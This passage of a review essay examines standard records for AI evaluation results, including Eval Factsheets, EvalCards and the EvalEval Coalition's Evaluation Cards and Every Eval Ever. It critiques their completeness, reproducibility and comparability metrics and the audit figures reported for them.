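NIST released SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating uplift, on 24 November 2026 and invited comments until 22 February 2027. The draft is too recent for a published trial to have followed it. Its title refers to "SI-driven uplift" because an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of AI, but NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines the new term essentially as existing law defines AI.

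NIST could help with the remedies that no single research team can provide. Paskov and colleagues point out that shared tasks and standard comparison groups require many organisations to agree, and a government institute is better placed than a university laboratory to bring them together. NIST could also ask developers to keep a model unchanged for the length of a trial.

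## Evaluation Cards and other standard records of results

People who want to compare models often have to collect scores from leaderboards, papers, model reports and company blogs. These sources may use different names for the same test, and many leave out the settings. Several groups have therefore designed standard records for evaluations. Some are forms that people fill in, and others are databases that software fills from public sources.

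### Forms that people fill in

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for describing an evaluation method. The Meta team analysed hundreds of existing evaluations and settled on 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, in five groups. The table applies the form to HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs.

| Dimension | Question | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
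| Context | Who made it, and when? | OpenAI, 2021 |
| Scope | What does it evaluate? | Whether code written by a model works |
| Structure | What is it built from? | New problems, written by programmers |
| Method | How does it work? | A program runs the code against tests |
| Alignment | Is it reliable, valid and robust? | The tests are public, so models may have trained on them |

("Alignment" here means that the test fits what it should measure. It has nothing to do with aligning AI systems.)

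A factsheet describes a test, not any model's score on it, so every model report that uses HumanEval could link to the same factsheet. This saves work, but any mistake in the factsheet then affects every report that links to it. The example factsheet for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, describes the benchmark as a "continuous arena" with a leaderboard that changes weekly. That description sounds like Chatbot Arena, which the factsheet lists separately as a similar benchmark. Evaluation specialists wrote this example, so busier people will probably make similar mistakes.

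EvalCards cover one model each. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers and sorted the reporting failures they describe into three kinds. Failures of reproducibility are missing details that prevent others from repeating or checking a test. Failures of accessibility make results hard to find or understand. Failures of accountability leave readers with little evidence about risks and no clear way to dispute a claim. (Dhar and colleagues called the third kind "governance" in an earlier version.)

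A card lists the languages tested, each score with its metric and prompting method, and any risk assessment by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues tried to complete cards for three models from public documents:

| Model | Capability scores | Scores with a known metric | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 9 | 9 | One average over six datasets |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 11 | 5 | None found |
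| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 | None found |

Even for OLMo, whose developers are unusually open, the team often had to search other papers and benchmark websites to find the metric. The team found no outside risk assessment for any of the three models. Qwen's release blog gave 119 training languages but didn't make clear which of them the developers had tested. Three models are too few to represent the industry, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the cards' usefulness still needs testing.

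Audit Cards, from 2025, record the context of an audit. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose ReproEvalCard for systems that use language models in several steps, after finding that 75% of 55 papers on such systems omitted how the team controlled randomness.

The main objection to all of them is the work of filling them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that new forms repeat work developers already do for model reports, and that such documentation has not been widely adopted. They also say that model cards are widely adopted. Both claims can be true, because developers choose what to put in a model card, so the format can spread while many of its fields stay empty. There seems to be no count of how many benchmarks have a factsheet or how many models have an EvalCard.

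### Filling the records with software

Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, is a separate project from the similarly named EvalCards, though Dhar worked on both. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research community. Anka Reuel, one of its lead authors, also led BetterBench. The project's software collects existing information about models, benchmarks and results, and shows readers which details are missing.

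The team reviewed earlier recommendations on AI evaluation to decide what a record should contain. It started with 748 candidate papers and included 52. Two people independently coded 730 recommendations from the included papers and agreed closely. About 44% of the recommendations concerned reporting and transparency, while 2% concerned the tools for running tests.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours well-known work. Experts suggested 27 of the candidates, and nine more came from citations. All 36 passed the first screening, which removed about 90% of the papers found through database searches.

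The team grouped the recommendations into five categories:

| Category | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Design | Goals, construct, how the developers wrote the items |
| Before execution | Scoring rules, held-out questions, checks for leaked questions |
| Execution | Run logs, changes made during the test |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, maintenance |
| Reporting and publication | Interpretation, costs, materials for replication |

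Only some of these became fields in the database. Software can't extract a pilot run that no document mentions, so the team kept items that were likely to appear in published material. That left 28 fields, which the software fills mainly from three kinds of source:

| Source | What it supplies | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Scores, settings and who ran the test | Logs from evaluation software, copied leaderboards, contributors |
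| Auto-BenchmarkCards | A benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations | Papers and online repositories, summarised by a language model |
| Model catalogues | Release date, size and whether the weights are public | Lists that volunteers maintain |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. Auto-BenchmarkCards checks its summaries against their sources and marks statements that the sources may not support. This check can catch an invented fact, but it can't detect when a summary leaves out something important.

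### Tracing a score

A claim such as "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" is vague, because "MATH" can refer to several tests. Evaluation Cards replaces the name with a path through five levels:

| Level | What it means | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
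| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can now see that the score covers only part of MATH-500 and that it comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. But the path has no level for the model's settings. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, also from Artificial Analysis, and doesn't explain why the two scores differ. The split or a different reasoning setting might account for it.

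Combining sources can also create errors that neither source contains. In one of the paper's examples, the software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond and recorded a score of 84.3%, or 167 of the 198 questions. The software attaches a benchmark description to every score, but here it attached the one for the full GPQA, which has 448 questions. A reader who used 448 would calculate a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points instead of about 5.1.

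### The four signals

For each record, the software calculates four signals. The team chose them because evaluators and policy staff raised the same concerns in interviews.

| Signal | Question |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record contain the settings needed to run the test again? |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation is there? |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and has anyone else reported one? |
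| Comparability | Do scores from different set-ups or reporters agree? |

**Reproducibility.** The version in the paper requires two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. If *t* is 1 when the record states the temperature and 0 when it doesn't, and *m* is the same for the maximum length, the warning is

*G* = 1 − *t* × *m*

so a record gets a warning (*G* = 1) if either setting is missing. Tests of agents must also state the software that ran them, the plan for the evaluation and its limits, such as a cap on time or cost.

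Reporting these settings is necessary for many tests but rarely sufficient. The hypothetical Teams A and B could both have reported them and avoided a warning without telling readers that only one team had allowed a calculator.

The site's plain-language view can also mislead. It translates the warning as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", but a record can trigger the warning even when it contains the full prompt and lacks only the temperature.

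**Completeness.** Each of the 28 fields gets a score *s* between 0 and 1. Most fields are either present or absent, but one with four parts, two of them filled, gets 0.5. The result is the average:

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₈) ÷ 28

A benchmark with three full fields gets 3 ÷ 28, or 10.7%. As in BetterBench, every item has the same weight.

A label on each score shows whether the model's developer, an outside party or a collaboration between them reported it. Another label shows whether several reports exist. OpenAI reported 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. The labels depend on what the reporters declare about themselves. The software also attaches risks from a catalogue maintained by IBM, but these don't affect any number.

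**Comparability.** The software compares the highest and lowest scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. It gives a warning if

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The gap is 14.2 percentage points, so the software gives a warning and lists any differences in set-up that it can find.

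The threshold does not depend on the number of questions. On a test with 30 questions, the software gives a warning if one evaluator records two more correct answers than the other, which could easily be due to chance. On a test with 12,000 questions, it gives no warning for a gap of 4 points, even though that is 480 answers, far too many to be due to chance.

### The audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each entry in their audit is one combination of a model, a benchmark path and a metric.

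| Finding | Figure | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that lack at least one required setting | 96.5% | 50,461 entries |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Model–benchmark pairs with only one reporter | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs |
| Groups with several reporters whose scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups |

(The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. The list of participants has 12 people on it. These differences are too small to affect the findings.)

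The 96.5% shows how little usable information the collection contains, but developers and evaluators may have published more. A program that copies a leaderboard's table won't record the temperature, even if a linked page or the public code states it. Dhar and colleagues found all nine OLMo metrics only by following references, which such a program wouldn't do. The figure for agents also looks suspicious, because the evaluation plan and limits are missing from 100% of those entries. The paper's list of fields taken from Every Eval Ever includes neither, so the software may have had nowhere to find them.

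The comparison between developers and outsiders has the same problem. For 180 model–benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers' records contained 0.0% of the required settings on average, compared with 16.6% for outsiders. Developers may well disclose less, but the collection method alone would also produce a gap if more of the outsiders' results came directly from software logs and more of the developers' came from published tables. Searching the original sources by hand for a random sample of the incomplete entries could settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

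The finding on completeness is the weakest of the four. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a summary from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a summary average 93% and the rest average 11%. Two fields, for a preregistered plan and for whether the benchmark is still maintained, are empty for every benchmark in the collection, so those with a summary are already at the maximum of 26 out of 28 fields, or 93%. The median of 10.7% mostly reflects the two-thirds of benchmarks without a summary. It would rise sharply if the team generated the missing summaries, even if benchmark developers added no documentation.

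The finding that most pairs have results from only one organisation is more convincing, though the collection has gaps here too. The paper cites FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI has reported a GPT-5 score, but Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tests leading models on it independently. The percentage also gives obscure tests the same weight as famous ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 41.4% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

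The 51.9% figure needs the most care. About 900 pairs had more than one reporter, but the audit compared scores in only 181 groups. Measured against all 900 pairs, the share with a large disagreement is 7.2%. It is also unclear what the 181 groups are. The text calls them "multi-organization", but the formula sorts reporters only into developers, outsiders and collaborations, so it would treat two outside organisations as one party. This seems to matter a lot for MMLU-Pro, where the paper's text reports large disagreements for 6 models but its screenshot of the site shows them for 82 of 172.

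### Errors in matching names

To compare results, the software has to recognise that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" refer to the same model. It first looks for an exact match in a list of known names, then tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then with certain endings removed. If it still finds no match, it keeps the original name and leaves it for a person to review.

Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand:

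| Kind of name | Correct |
|---|---|
| Models | 98.3% |
| Metrics | 86.7% |
| Benchmarks | 77.4% |

If the errors were independent, only about 66% of results would have all three names right. The team had also refined its rules on the same collection, so the software will probably do worse on new names.

The two kinds of error bias the audit in different directions. If the software treats one benchmark as two, it misses that two organisations tested the same thing, which makes the 98.2% too high. This error can't change the result much. If the software recognises each organisation's name for a benchmark 77.4% of the time, it will recognise both names about 60% of the time, so the true share of pairs with several reporters might be 3% instead of 1.8%.

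If the software treats two different benchmarks or models as one, it reports disagreements that don't exist. Because the sample is small, such errors could noticeably change the 51.9% figure. If 30 of the 94 disagreements were false matches, the correct figure would be 64 of 151, or 42%. One of the paper's examples may be a false match. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, it contrasts a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with 61.8% from the evaluation group Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes and the paper doesn't specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

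The software deliberately groups dated versions of GPT-4o under one name and keeps the date in a separate field. It also groups compressed copies of an open model with the original, although compression can lower a model's score.

### Run logs from evaluation software

The best way to avoid missing settings is to save them when the test runs. Many evaluators already use software that can do this, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and HELM from Stanford University. The evaluator chooses the questions, model, settings and scoring method. The program sends the questions to the model, scores the replies and saves a log, which can contain the settings and every prompt and reply.

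Every Eval Ever has converters that translate logs from all three programs into its common format. In a copy of the collection, EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, one row records that Arcadia Impact tested Grok 2 on GAIA with version 0.3.87 of Inspect and got an accuracy of 3.8%. Nobody had to enter these details by hand. The row labels the benchmark simply "GAIA", which is probably too broad. The exact score is one in 26, which no whole number of correct answers on the full set of 466 GAIA questions could produce, so the run probably covered only part of the benchmark.

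A record can be valid without containing what another team would need:

| Information in an Every Eval Ever record | Required? |
|---|---|
| Model, score and the evaluator's relationship to the developer | Yes |
| Evaluation software and its version | Yes, but the version can be "unknown" |
| Temperature and maximum output length | No |
| Margin of error | No |
| Results for each question | No |

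The format has to be permissive to include old leaderboards, many of which never published these details. In the paper's example from HELM, both the software version and the service that ran the model are "unknown". A stricter format would exclude such results, so readers would lose the scores as well as the settings.

Logs are also useful because different programs can give different scores, a problem that *Every Eval Ever* says a common format should help researchers study. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% in one source, 70.4% in another and 12.0% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The questions have up to ten options, so 12% is close to guessing. That leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, which can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, without letting it write any reasoning. If the leaderboard used this method,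 that would explain the low score. Temperature has no effect in such a test, but the paper's reproducibility signal would still have required it.

Automatic logging doesn't help if a developer uses private software and publishes only a table. Complete logs also reveal the test questions. Evaluators who keep their questions private can still share the settings and overall scores, because the file with results for each question is optional.

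### Who uses the records

The collection has grown since June. The site's undated front page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives a total of 134,652 entries, up from 50,461 in the audit. Outsiders reported 92% of them and developers 8%, and 78% of all entries lack at least one setting.

The fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the signal has changed. It now counts only the settings that apply to each test, and EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists more of them, including the reasoning budget, software version and number of attempts. The new version is better because it shouldn't penalise a test for omitting an irrelevant temperature. However, the site's guide for policymakers still gives the figure EvalEval Coalition wrote before the change, that about 3% of scores have complete settings,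 so two officials could take figures of 22% and 3% from the same site.

Developers can add results to Every Eval Ever and cross-post them to Hugging Face, where they appear on the model's page. According to EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, results get a "verified" mark if an organisation submits them through its own Hugging Face account. The mark seems to confirm who posted a score, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that someone had checked it.

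The work has drawn some interest from outside the original team. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes IBM as part of the group behind the common format. A proposal within Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, would use the format to store results from Drupal's AI tests. Reuel and colleagues also mention contact with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, but neither seems to have adopted the records.

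The evidence that the records help readers comes mainly from the 12 interviews. One policy participant preferred Evaluation Cards to other ways of reviewing results, and another thought they saved a lot of time. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and showed them the tool themselves, so some of the praise may have been politeness. They plan more systematic tests with users.

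Reuel and colleagues also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The site gives no grades, but it offers developers a checklist for raising their signals.

No study seems to have tested whether developers disclose more because of these records. The coalition could look for an effect by applying the current definitions to its older data and following the same developers over time. The headline percentages are unsuitable for this because they also change whenever a new contributor adds a large batch of results.
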